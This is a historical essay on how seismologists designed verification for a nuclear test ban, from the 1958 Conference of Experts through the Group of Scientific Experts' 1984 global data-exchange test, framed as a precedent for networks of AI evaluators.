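# From the Group of Scientific Experts to the nuclear test-ban monitoring system, and what it suggests for networks of AI evaluators

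## Why a nuclear test ban depended on seismology, 1957 to 1975

The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) consisted of government-appointed experts, mostly seismologists, who met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to design and test a way of checking compliance with a ban on nuclear explosions. It worked under what is now the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the forum that negotiates arms control treaties by consensus. Its design became the seismic part of the International Monitoring System (IMS), the network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories that belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. The network runs today, although the treaty is not in force. People who work on agreements about artificial intelligence cite this history because experts from rival states worked out how to check a treaty before their governments began negotiating it, and because several governments now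 have a network of AI evaluators that might attempt something similar. The value of this precedent depends first on the problem the seismologists had to solve.

### What the ground can reveal

A nuclear explosion in the air is hard to hide because it sends out low-frequency sound and large amounts of radioactive material. An explosion in the ocean makes sound that carries for thousands of kilometres. Deep underground, the debris stays in place and only a vibration gets out. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a chapter by staff of the treaty's organisation in Vienna, therefore regard an underground site as the most likely choice for a secret test.

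The explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards on all sides. The push travels through the Earth as sound does through air, in a P-wave ("primary", because it reaches a distant station first). Earthquakes make P-waves too, but an earthquake begins when two blocks of rock slip past each other, so it pushes in some directions and pulls in others. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by the seismologists Sykes and Evernden, contrasts the nearly symmetrical waves of an explosion with the strongly lopsided pattern of an earthquake. In principle, an analyst with records from all around the source could tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground, which is upward everywhere for an explosion but downward at some stations for an earthquake. In practice, background noise easily hides the first movement of a weak signal.

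Seismologists later found better ways to tell explosions from earthquakes. The method that Coyne and colleagues rate as most effective compares two magnitudes of the same event, one measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior and one from the slower waves that run along its surface. An explosion has a smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same interior-wave magnitude. The early negotiators did not have this method. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the fullest technical account of the period, found that up to 1963 experts considered almost nothing but P-waves when they discussed how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

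*Seismology and CTBT Verification* divides monitoring into several tasks. Detecting an event means noticing its signals and grouping those from different stations that belong to the same source. Locating it means using the arrival times to estimate where it happened, with a margin of error. Identifying it means deciding whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. A network detects more events than it can identify, and diplomats in the early 1960s argued about the unidentified ones.

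How large an explosion can the network miss? That question needs two scales. Yield is the energy of the explosion, in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons, of chemical explosive. Magnitude is the size of the seismic signal, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means ten times the ground motion. Richards and Zavales give this relation, published in 1981, for explosions in wet tuff (a soft volcanic rock) at the Nevada Test Site:

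m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. Take an event of magnitude 4.75. Subtracting 3.92 leaves 0.83, dividing by 0.81 gives about 1.02, and ten to that power is between 10 and 11 kt. For the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the relation published in 1992 is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, and the same magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kt. The rock around the shot and the rock along the path both affect how much of the energy arrives. So a magnitude by itself does not give a yield. One has to know the site, and in 1958 no one outside the United States had fired a nuclear device underground.

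Detecting weak signals calls for a seismic array. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute where they worked, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe an array as a group of seismometers spread over an area and connected to one centre. A wave from a given direction reaches the instruments one after another. The centre shifts each record by the matching delay and adds the records together, so the signal builds up while the noise, which differs between instruments, partly cancels. If the noise at each instrument were independent, the signal-to-noise ratio would improve by the square root of the number of instruments. The delays that produce the strongest sum also indicate the direction of the source.

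A state could try to hide a test by firing the device in an underground cavity large enough that the surrounding rock flexes instead of being crushed. This technique, called decoupling, weakens the seismic waves. The state could also wait for a large earthquake and fire at the same time, so that the earthquake's waves mask those of the explosion.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In March 1954, fallout from a 15-megaton American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The United States wanted a working control system before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, trace the resolution of this dispute to the 1957 disarmament talks in London, where the Soviet Union unexpectedly announced in June that it would accept control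 posts on its own territory. Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, proposed that technical experts meet to work out what such control would require, but the Soviet side at first refused.

On 19 September 1957, the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device in Nevada and the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. It did so partly because test crews had been losing up to three weeks at a time waiting for winds that would carry fallout away from people. Rainier also gave seismologists their first data on such an explosion, and their only data for a year. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that stations had detected the shot no farther than 250 miles (400 km) away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales criticize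 the corrected figure too. They found many other signals of about the same size on the Alaskan seismogram within the same 24 hours, and about ten earthquakes a day, worldwide, make waves comparable to Rainier's. An analyst who already knew the time of the shot could identify its signal, but one who did not would have needed matching records from other stations, so the 3,700 km figure overstated what a single station could do.

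In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow once the experts had finished their work. The US government meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Neither side cleared up the misunderstanding, and their delegations reflected it. The Americans sent physicists with three fairly junior State Department observers, while the Soviets included a senior diplomat.

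The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. They agreed fairly quickly about explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder, and they determined the size of the whole network. The Western experts held that five stations must record a clear first motion before anyone could rule an event an earthquake. The Americans calculated that doing this for nine in ten events equivalent to one kiloton or more would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation offered 100 to 110 and suggested that existing seismic observatories could fill the gaps. The Western experts replied that someone at an observatory could reverse the recorded direction of first motion by switching a few wires, so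 a network could not rely on stations controlled by the state under suspicion.

The two sides reached agreement by relaxing the target from one kiloton to five. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, sketched a network for the new target that both accepted. Later writers give its size as anything from 160 to 180 posts. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference and its report, lists 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. The totals vary because those of 170 or 180 include the ships. The posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake-prone areas and farther apart elsewhere, each with an array of about ten seismometers and some 30 specialists. Between 15 and 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union. Scoville considered this a major Soviet concession, and he came away convinced that Moscow had no plan to test in secret.

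The agreed network would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and the rest would need on-site inspection. Soviet experts put the rest at 20 events a year and American experts at 100, according to Richards and Zavales; Scoville gives the two figures only as the ends of one range. Nobody had yet measured the number, and for the diplomats the gap was the difference between one inspection somewhere in the world every two and a half weeks and two every week. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, later estimated that between a seventh and a sixth of such events would fall in the Soviet Union and China. Applying that share to the 1958 figures gives about three inspections a year there on the Soviet estimate and about fifteen on the American one. These rough figures are close to the quotas later demanded for Soviet territory, which were three inspections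 for the Soviet government and twelve to twenty for the American government.

In an inspection, a team of foreigners would search the suspect area for fresh mine shafts, tunnels and signs of heavy transport, and might then drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviet government saw this as an opportunity for espionage. The experts accepted the principle of inspection but did not settle who would order one. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. From then on, revising the estimate of unidentified earthquakes also meant revising the number of foreign teams on Soviet soil.

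### The estimates move, 1959 to 1963

In October 1958 the United States conducted another series of nuclear tests in Nevada, called Hardtack II, and in January 1959 its negotiators presented the results in Geneva. The seismic signals were weaker than expected, so more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given yield. The United States now estimated that the agreed network would identify nine in ten events only at 20 kilotons or above. Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 events above five kilotons would go unidentified each year.

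A second round of technical talks, in November and December 1959, went badly. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs them from the verbatim records. The Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report as binding and the new data as mere opinion. His colleagues objected that the American seismograph did not match the 1958 specification, although no existing instrument did. They also wanted to exclude readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosions, with some justification, because the structure of the upper mantle weakens the waves at those distances. The Americans insisted on using every reading.

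The two delegations derived different formulas from the same explosions. The American fit was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. They nearly agree at 20 kt, but at one kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Because small earthquakes vastly outnumber larger ones, that half-unit gap led to very different counts of the earthquakes each year that were at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans counted 25,000 and the Soviets, in the end, 3,000. The formula from 1981 gives 3.92 for one kiloton in Nevada, about halfway between the two.

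Barth found that every scientist's position followed his nationality, but the record does not show that the experts simply took orders. He found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, who favoured a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, presented the theory of decoupling together. With so few explosions to study, both sides' readings of the evidence were defensible, and people chose the one that fitted what they feared most.

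Time was unkind to the American one. Richards and Zavales compare the numbers behind Romney's 1959 testimony with those that seismologists later accepted:

| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Magnitude down to which a good global network detects reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a Nevada explosion of magnitude 4.75 | about 19 kt | about 10 kt |
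| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion | 100 to 500 | about zero |

All four errors made monitoring look harder than it was.

A nuclear test might also be hidden by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a big enough cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a 1-kiloton one. The Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would have no effect or might even strengthen the signal. Small chemical explosions in cavities soon supported Latter's principle, though with a smaller factor. Building a cavity for a nuclear test was harder. In 1962 the Americans planned one for a yield of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more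 than that without starting construction, even though they were not trying to keep the project secret.

The White House responded to Hardtack and decoupling by setting up a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, which reported in March 1959. The panel thought a cavity would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, whereas Latter had spoken of a factor of 300. In the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, it proposed using 100 seismometers at a post instead of ten, which it estimated would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. The factor would have been 3.2 if the noise at each seismometer were perfectly independent. The panel also proposed placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones, which it estimated would let the network identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events.

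The panel's most lasting advice was to raise national support for American seismology from about $0.7 million a year to some $18 million. The government agreed to pay and gave the programme, Vela Uniform, to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. By 1970 the programme had spent about $450 million, Ringdal and colleagues report. Part of this paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, some 125 stations in more than 60 countries that recorded in a common format on photographic paper. Until then a station's records had rarely left the institution that owned them. The network served earthquake research as much as test detection, and its data helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

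Vela and the tests around it had mixed results. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt device, in New Mexican salt, and it produced stronger seismic waves than a 5 kt shot in Nevada. This was the Americans' first clear sign that the relationship between magnitude and yield varies from place to place. Soviet scientists had earlier reported that 660 tons of TNT, fired in Kirgizia in March 1960, shook the ground as much as 5 kt in Nevada, but Latter had not believed it. Analysts also made a large error in locating Gnome, placing it at a depth of about 130 km when it was at around 350 metres. Under the Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake.

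The Soviet Union turned out to have fewer shallow earthquakes than experts had expected. In March 1962, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), American and British experts still expected to detect about 125 shallow events a year there at magnitude 4.75 or slightly below. Better records soon cut the count of shallow Soviet earthquakes above 4.75 to about 40. The number that would remain unidentified fell even more sharply. Jacobson and Stein put the usual earlier estimate at 60 to 100 a year above that magnitude, and the estimate after Vela at 10 to 15. The United States had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections. Under the new estimate, that quota would have covered every unidentified event above the threshold the United States had proposed.

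Washington lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections. By then it had also dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to ban underground tests of every size. Without a threshold, it expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments discussed putting sealed automatic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", on Soviet territory. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept three. The talks stopped there in January 1963.

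In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban the nuclear tests they could detect without each other's help. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. It has no verification provisions because each party could rely on its national technical means, meaning its own sensors and aircraft.

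Accounts differ on how far seismology was to blame for the failure to agree on a comprehensive ban. Ringdal and colleagues write that the scientific basis for monitoring underground tests did not yet exist. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the participants, conclude that the extent of control was a political and diplomatic question which research could inform but not settle. The evidence mostly favours Jacobson and Stein. A correct estimate in 1959 would have removed much of the American case for a large quota of inspections, but it would not have made Khrushchev willing to accept more than three. A comprehensive ban would also have lacked the votes in the US Senate, even if the two sides had agreed on a number. Still, the bad estimates gave opponents on both sides respectable grounds for holding out. Jacobson and Stein also identify a procedural fault as a major stumbling block.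 The experts of 1958 disbanded after writing their report, so no standing body was responsible for assessing new data, and each government could accept or reject the data as it suited.

### Better science without a negotiation, 1963 to 1973

Testing moved underground and continued at about one explosion a week for thirty years. A 1974 treaty between the two superpowers only capped underground tests at 150 kt. Meanwhile, the United States built an array of 525 seismic sensors across 200 km of Montana and paid for a large array in Norway, and Britain set up arrays at home and in Canada, Australia and India. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the network proposed in 1958. They estimate that with that network, monitoring capability would have been about ten times better still.

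Sweden had meanwhile suggested a different way to organise the work. In the summer of 1962 its delegate in Geneva, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that some 800 seismic stations were already operating around the world, and that stations in 65 countries had reported a French underground test of 1 May to the US Coast and Geodetic Survey within six weeks. She preferred to build on these stations because it would cost far less, and because she doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers only policing a treaty. She thought they would stay with the task if they could do it alongside their ordinary research. The draft treaty that Britain and the United States put forward on 27 August included both existing stations and new ones built for the purpose, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it still provided for on-site inspections.

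In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions*, the findings of seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. It covers detection, location and discrimination, with appendices on decoupling, the relation between amplitude and yield, and what a network of 44 stations could achieve. According to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), the seismologists found that explosions of 10 kt or more could be detected anywhere in the world, and those of 1 to 10 kt in most regions, depending on the geology. Below 1 kt detection remained difficult, especially if the tester set off the explosion in a cavity. Fifty to a hundred good stations would be enough, whereas in 1958 experts had asked for at least 160 posts to detect explosions down to 5 kt. Delegates at the United Nations praised the study, but no negotiation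 followed from it.

By 1973 a resolution before the US Senate cited "significant progress" in detecting and identifying underground tests as one reason to seek a comprehensive ban. On 10 July that year the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD), as the Geneva forum was then called, held a meeting with experts. Console, who attended for Italy, lists seven papers, from Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy. Most of them reported national research, on subjects such as how to determine magnitudes or how earthquakes and explosions differed in the recordings of a single Japanese observatory.

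Two young researchers from the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided afterwards that occasional meetings of this kind would never lead to anything concrete. Console takes this from an account that Dahlman published with colleagues in 2020, so it was written with hindsight. They wanted a group that would keep working from one session to the next under the CCD, with a mandate from governments and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed a group along these lines to the conference in the spring of 1976, and the CCD created the GSE that July.

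## A standing group of experts and its first design, 1976 to 1979

On 26 March 1976 Sweden gave the CCD a working paper on how countries could co-operate to monitor a test ban. Norway, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States followed in April with papers on seismology. On 22 April the Swedish delegation submitted draft terms of reference for a group of government experts, which it hoped would meet that summer.

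Countries that did research in this field supported the proposal, though not all of them warmly. Basham (1976), a Canadian government seismologist, described his own delegation's support as "belated and unenthusiastic" in *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban*. He was writing for officials who had to decide how far to get involved. Canada already sent microfilm of all its seismograms to international archives, so other states would use Canadian records to police a ban whether Canada took part or not. He argued that taking part would at least let Canada make sure its data were accurate and have some influence on how others interpreted them. He also asked whether the discussions might be a useful step towards a ban even if Canada doubted that international verification would work. His options for contributing to a future data exchange would cost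 little, ranging from no extra money to three posts and $70,000 a year.

The CCD decided on 22 July 1976 to set up an ad hoc group of scientific experts to consider how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events, and asked it to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system. According to Console's summary of the mandate, the experts had to select a global network from existing or planned stations, work out how to send data promptly between stations and data centres, and describe the centres' equipment, procedures and costs.

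The mandate covered only seismology. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) attributes this to "political reasons", which he does not specify. He adds that nobody regarded the work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. Basham (1977) notes in *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* that the terms of reference also did not cover how a government would use the data to accuse another of cheating, and that the members had never formally discussed this.

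Even within seismology, explosive yield was too delicate a subject. Anyone checking compliance with the 1974 limit of 150 kt had to estimate yields from seismic magnitudes. American experts objected to the subject at the first session, so the group moved it to an appendix. A year later, all the figures and tables were removed from the appendix, along with a passage on how the relation between magnitude and yield differed between the American and Soviet test sites.

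### Who came and who stayed away

Twenty-one members of the CCD and six invited non-members (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Norway) sent experts to at least one of the first four sessions. Only 16 of these 27 countries came to the first session, in August 1976. They included the United States and India, which had set off a nuclear device two years earlier. According to Console's list, the Soviet Union and Britain did not attend, and Romania was the only member of the Warsaw Pact that did.

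A Soviet expert, Passetchnik, was present by February 1977. Basham (1977), in *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, found him fairly active in the discussions, although Passetchnik said his delegation was not yet ready to contribute drafts. France and China stayed away, according to an April 1978 editorial in *Nature* reprinted in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1978), so two of the five recognised nuclear powers had no part in the first design.

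### A formal body with informal habits

The GSE was legally a formal body. An intergovernmental conference created it, governments appointed its members, and it reported to the conference after every session. In 1977 the CCD extended its spring session by a week solely so that the group could meet. Governments also checked its drafts. Officials in two Canadian departments, for example, had about four weeks to review the first full text of the final report.

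The daily work was much looser. At the first session the members elected Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR as scientific secretary. Ericsson served until he died in November 1982, and Ringdal served for all of the group's twenty years. The members agreed to work from papers that individual experts wrote, alone or with a few colleagues, and Ringdal then combined these into one report. They also drew up a provisional table of contents at that session. Each chapter went to a small drafting group under a convenor, who brought a text to Geneva, took criticism and rewrote it. Varghese of India, for instance, wrote the review of earlier studies by himself, using copies his American and British colleagues had sent him.

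The group met for four weeks in 1977, over three sessions. The two-week summer session began with a week of informal working meetings, and the plenary in the second week usually approved what had been agreed in the first. Several members already knew one another from the governing council of the International Seismological Centre in Britain, which collects earthquake readings from around the world. Console's photographs of receptions, mostly from the 1980s, show that many became friends.

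Basham's reports, which were confidential and therefore frank, show more clearly what the private contacts achieved, though they give only one delegation's view. The experts disagreed, for example, about testing the system. Norway wanted to start planning at once and have results before the end of 1978, while the Soviet experts proposed a trial only after a treaty had entered into force. Suyehiro of Japan, who had to write the chapter, could not reconcile the contributions, so he met privately with five colleagues from the United States, Sweden, Britain and Canada and produced a memorandum. The Soviet delegation supported it, while Denmark and Norway wanted more detail. The informal talks produced an agreement only by postponing the dispute, as the resulting chapter left detailed planning until the CCD had considered the report and decided whether to go on.

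Delegates also said things in private that differed from their formal statements. Basham reports that the Swedish experts privately admitted that each government would decide for itself whether an event was an explosion, but in formal statements they pressed for international centres that would collect extensive data for identifying events.

The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts worked by consensus, and in its third report, published in 1984, it called both of its earlier reports consensus reports. Basham expected the first report to contain no dissenting views and nothing that would surprise a seismologist. He was tempted to conclude that its visibility mattered most: some two dozen seismologists from East, West and the non-aligned states had argued for two years and reached a common view.

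### The design of March 1978

Ericsson presented the first report to the CCD on 9 March 1978, in time for the United Nations special session on disarmament that May. It recommended a network of more than fifty seismic stations, a way to exchange their data, and international centres to process the data for every participating state.

To see what such a network could do, the group worked out examples with up to 50 short-period and 50 long-period stations, each assuming that different stations would be available. Short-period instruments respond best to vibrations of about a second or less and pick up P-waves. Long-period instruments record the slower surface waves. The group chose stations using a NORSAR study that estimated how well each of 478 existing stations detected earthquakes. Filson, an American member, calculated what the networks would detect and locate. At Soviet request, he added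 a hypothetical network in which every station was as quiet as the new American digital observatories. Basham suspected that the Soviet experts wanted the results to look as favourable as possible, to support their government's position that national technical means and data exchange were enough.

Unlike the experts of 1958, the GSE had no target for the smallest explosion its network had to identify, which made it hard to say where new stations were needed. Having no target also let the group avoid the dispute that had caused the earlier effort to fail, because it only had to report what a given set of stations could achieve and could leave governments to decide whether that was good enough. According to *Nature*'s editorial, the calculations meant that explosions of 1 or 2 kt in hard rock would probably be detected in most of the northern hemisphere, and that it might be possible to identify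 explosions as such down to 5 or 10 kt.

The group had difficulty getting information about Soviet stations. In February 1977 Passetchnik promised a list of them by about the next meeting. Filson suggested, half seriously, that everyone send sample seismograms to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station in the same way. Filson hoped this would get the group some Soviet records, but Passetchnik replied that it would be too great a burden on Basham. The Soviet Union eventually let the group include five of its stations in the calculations, but this did not amount to supplying data from them. According to the same editorial, even the informal exchange of readings between seismologists stopped on days when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

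The data came in two levels. Level I consisted of short measurements of every signal a station detected, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency, which the station would report routinely and with as little delay as possible. Level II consisted mainly of waveforms, the recorded ground motion, which a station would send only on request for an event of particular interest. Delegates disagreed about how much Level I should include. Japan feared that the work would overload many stations, while Sweden wanted enough measurements to start identifying events early.

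Level I data were short enough to send as telegrams, and the weather services already had a worldwide network for sending them, the Global Telecommunication System of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The group also considered ARPANET, an American research network and forerunner of the internet, which already carried seismic data to Norway and Britain. But the United States could not commit it to this use, and extending it worldwide would have cost far too much.

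The group spent much of the first week of its summer 1977 session discussing the data centres. The United States wanted the report to set out several options, to avoid committing itself, whereas Sweden and Bulgaria wanted a firm recommendation. Several delegates said that one centre was technically enough, and the Dutch delegate concluded that a second would be a political requirement and not the group's concern. The Soviet experts insisted on more than one because they wanted one in the Soviet Union, and pointed out that the weather network had main hubs in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. After four drafts the group proposed more than one standardised centre, for the sake of "a reliability acceptable to all". The Dutch objection was technically sound, but duplicate centres were a small concession for a design that the Soviet delegation would sign, and they prevented any single host country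 from controlling the processing.

The experts disagreed about what a centre should do with the data. Thirlaway of Britain wanted little more than an office that located events and passed on whatever else it received. Canada wanted it to screen out obvious earthquakes as well. The Finns and Norwegians seemed to have in mind a powerful centre that would do the verification itself. This had little chance, because the American, British and Soviet experts all wanted each state to judge the nature of an event for itself.

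### One earthquake, from seismogram to bulletin

After three more sessions, the group submitted a second report to the Committee on Disarmament, the CCD's successor, in July 1979. The report's appendices turn the outline into working instructions that specify which peak on a seismogram to measure, how to code the result and how to arrange the files at a data centre. They use one earthquake to illustrate the station's message and another to illustrate the centre's bulletin, so readers have to combine the two examples to follow how a single event would be processed (Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, 1979).

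An analyst at the station begins with the P-wave. In the example, dated 22 September 1978, it arrives at 19:19:02.0 Universal Time. The analyst marks the onset as clear, because it is readable to within 0.2 seconds, and the first movement as upward, though this is inconclusive from a single station. The analyst then measures the largest swing of the trace in each of four time windows and uses the instrument's known response to convert it into ground movement, which is 60 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in the first window. The analyst also measures the background noise just before the signal, later waves such as the surface waves, and anything else the station can provide from a list of 52 numbered items. Most events would need only the P-wave entries.

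The station in the example is an array, so it can estimate the source on its own. It places the earthquake in the South Pacific, 94 degrees of arc (more than 10,000 km) away, at 19:05:41. The wave had therefore travelled for 13 minutes and 21 seconds. The two magnitudes, 6.5 from waves through the Earth's interior and 6.4 from surface waves, are close together, as expected for an earthquake.

All this becomes a telegram of abbreviations and numbers that begins with SEISMO and ends with STOP. Seismologists already used an international code for such messages, and the group needed to add only about 30 new abbreviations, subject to the WMO's approval. Double brackets enclose remarks, for example that the signal looks like a quarry blast or that the station's clock was unreliable. The telegram then travels over the weather network to the international centres.

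A computer at each centre searches the incoming telegrams for arrivals that could have come from the same source and uses them to calculate the source's place, depth and time. It then works out when surface waves from that source should have reached each long-period station and attaches the readings that fit. To catch false matches, it checks whether a station was likely to detect an event of that size at that distance. Signals that fit no event go into a separate file.

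The result is an entry of a few lines in the bulletin. The sample entry is for an event in the Solomon Islands on 20 January 1978, at 00:24:21.6, plus or minus 7.3 seconds. Its latitude and longitude are each given to within 0.1 degrees, and its depth is 28 km, plus or minus 10 km. The location is based on data from 12 stations. The entry also gives an interior-wave magnitude of 5.1 and a surface-wave magnitude of 5.0, the number of stations used for each, and other measurements that help identify the type of event. It does not classify the event as an earthquake or an explosion. A government reading it could probably rule out a nuclear test from the depth alone, because even the shallowest depth within the margin, 18 km, is too deep for anyone to place a bomb.

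If an event looked suspicious, a government could ask for Level II data. For one event at one station, this meant 90 seconds of the P-wave, sampled 20 times a second, and 20 to 25 minutes of surface waves in three directions, sampled once a second. This comes to 5,700 16-bit computer words, compared with about 100 for a full set of Level I measurements of the same event. Ringdal and colleagues describe the difference as many orders of magnitude, but on these figures it is a factor of less than 60. The difference still mattered in 1979. The group assumed that half of its 50 stations had no digital recorder and would have to send copies of their paper or film records, and it allowed for only five requests a month. Level I data from the entire network would come to 156,300 words a day, or about 0.3 megabytes.

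The appendices also show how far the Soviet experts had come since February 1977. The model for a station's daily bulletin is a form that Soviet stations used. Another passage says the centres' data bank would serve the parties to a treaty on the "complete and general prohibition of nuclear-weapon tests". A Soviet expert probably wrote that passage, because the quoted phrase is almost word for word the title of the Soviet draft treaty of February 1977.

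### The three-power talks, 1977 to 1980

By the GSE's fourth session, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were holding their own talks on a comprehensive ban. The Swedish delegates decided not to press anything controversial during those talks, and Basham had no doubt that this was why the appendix on yield had shrunk. He also thought it conceivable that the CCD would begin to discuss an operational system in late 1978, and advised Canada to budget for one.

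The American government planned to rely mainly on its own monitoring network and still held that verification would be inadequate without some form of on-site inspection. It also wanted seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. According to Ringdal and colleagues, such stations would record high-frequency signals from a secret explosion that might not be detectable more than 3,000 km away. The GSE's network would include Soviet stations too, but Basham could not tell whether this would soften the American demand.

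In July 1980 the three governments reported their progress to the Committee on Disarmament. They had agreed on an international exchange of seismic data that closely resembled the GSE's design, with international data centres and transmission over the weather network. They had also agreed that a state could request an on-site inspection and that the other state could refuse if it gave reasons. They were still negotiating the special stations that each would have on its territory. The talks adjourned in November 1980, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume them.

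The GSE could continue without these talks because its mandate came from the larger conference. It had started on a third mandate in February 1980, and the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Progress Report to the Committee on Disarmament on the Tenth Session* (1980) records that it met that July, still under Ericsson. But it had lost the treaty it was preparing for. In 1977 the Soviet experts had wanted to postpone a full trial of the system until a treaty was in force, and after 1980 that could mean waiting indefinitely.

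## The first global test and the Soviet change of position, 1980 to 1990

Members of the GSE began exchanging data on a small scale without waiting for a treaty. In 1980 and 1981 many of them sent abbreviated Level I data, the short measurements of each detected signal, over the WMO's weather network. These exchanges had enough problems that the members wanted a larger trial. The WMO agreed to carry seismic messages regularly from December 1983. In August 1984 the group, now chaired by Ola Dahlman, submitted a plan for its first global technical test, GSETT-1.

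The Soviet Union took part, despite its experts' earlier wish to wait for a treaty. The narrow scope of the plan probably helped. It covered only the measurement, transmission and processing of Level I data, and left waveforms (Level II data) for later. The experts also stressed that they were testing methods, so nobody would use the results to calculate how small an explosion the network could detect.

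### Two months of telegrams

GSETT-1 ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with the first 12 days set aside for practice. Twenty-seven countries had signed up by August. After the group appealed for wider participation, ten more joined, including France, which had stayed away from the GSE's early sessions. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent data to three experimental data centres, in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Peter McGregor of Australia coordinated the test. The group's account is the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), which the experts adopted by consensus except for seven appendices of national results.

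Each country chose which stations to offer. The United States reported from six, one of them in Canada. The Soviet Union reported from one, at Obninsk near Moscow, almost 3,000 km from its main test site in Kazakhstan.

Analysts had to take at least 13 measurements from each signal, and could take more than 50 from a large, well-recorded event. Only 15 stations attempted the longer set. At most stations people still read the signals by eye from paper or film. At 15 stations in six countries a computer searched digital recordings for possible signals, and an analyst then checked them on a screen and threw out the false alarms. The work generally took one person up to eight hours a day, though some countries needed only two. Quarry blasts and swarms of small earthquakes added greatly to this work. New Zealand's station at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during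 the test.

Getting the measurements to the centres was harder. Only 74 per cent of the messages arrived at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after the centres asked for repeats. The figure was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru. Stations in the northern hemisphere got 89 per cent of their data to at least one centre, compared with 44 per cent for stations in the southern hemisphere. Many circuits to Africa and South America ran at 50 or 75 baud, the speed of a telex machine, so an average message of 1,100 characters took about two minutes or more. The group had planned a fourth data centre in Lima, but it never became fully operational, partly because the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic. The losses from the southern hemisphere were especially serious because it had few stations to begin with.

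Organisational problems added to the trouble caused by slow lines. Some countries announced their participation too late for the WMO to set up routes for their messages. Operators at some weather centres followed an old practice of splitting long messages into pages, which disrupted the automatic equipment at the other end. The group thought that such problems had probably caused more losses than technical faults.

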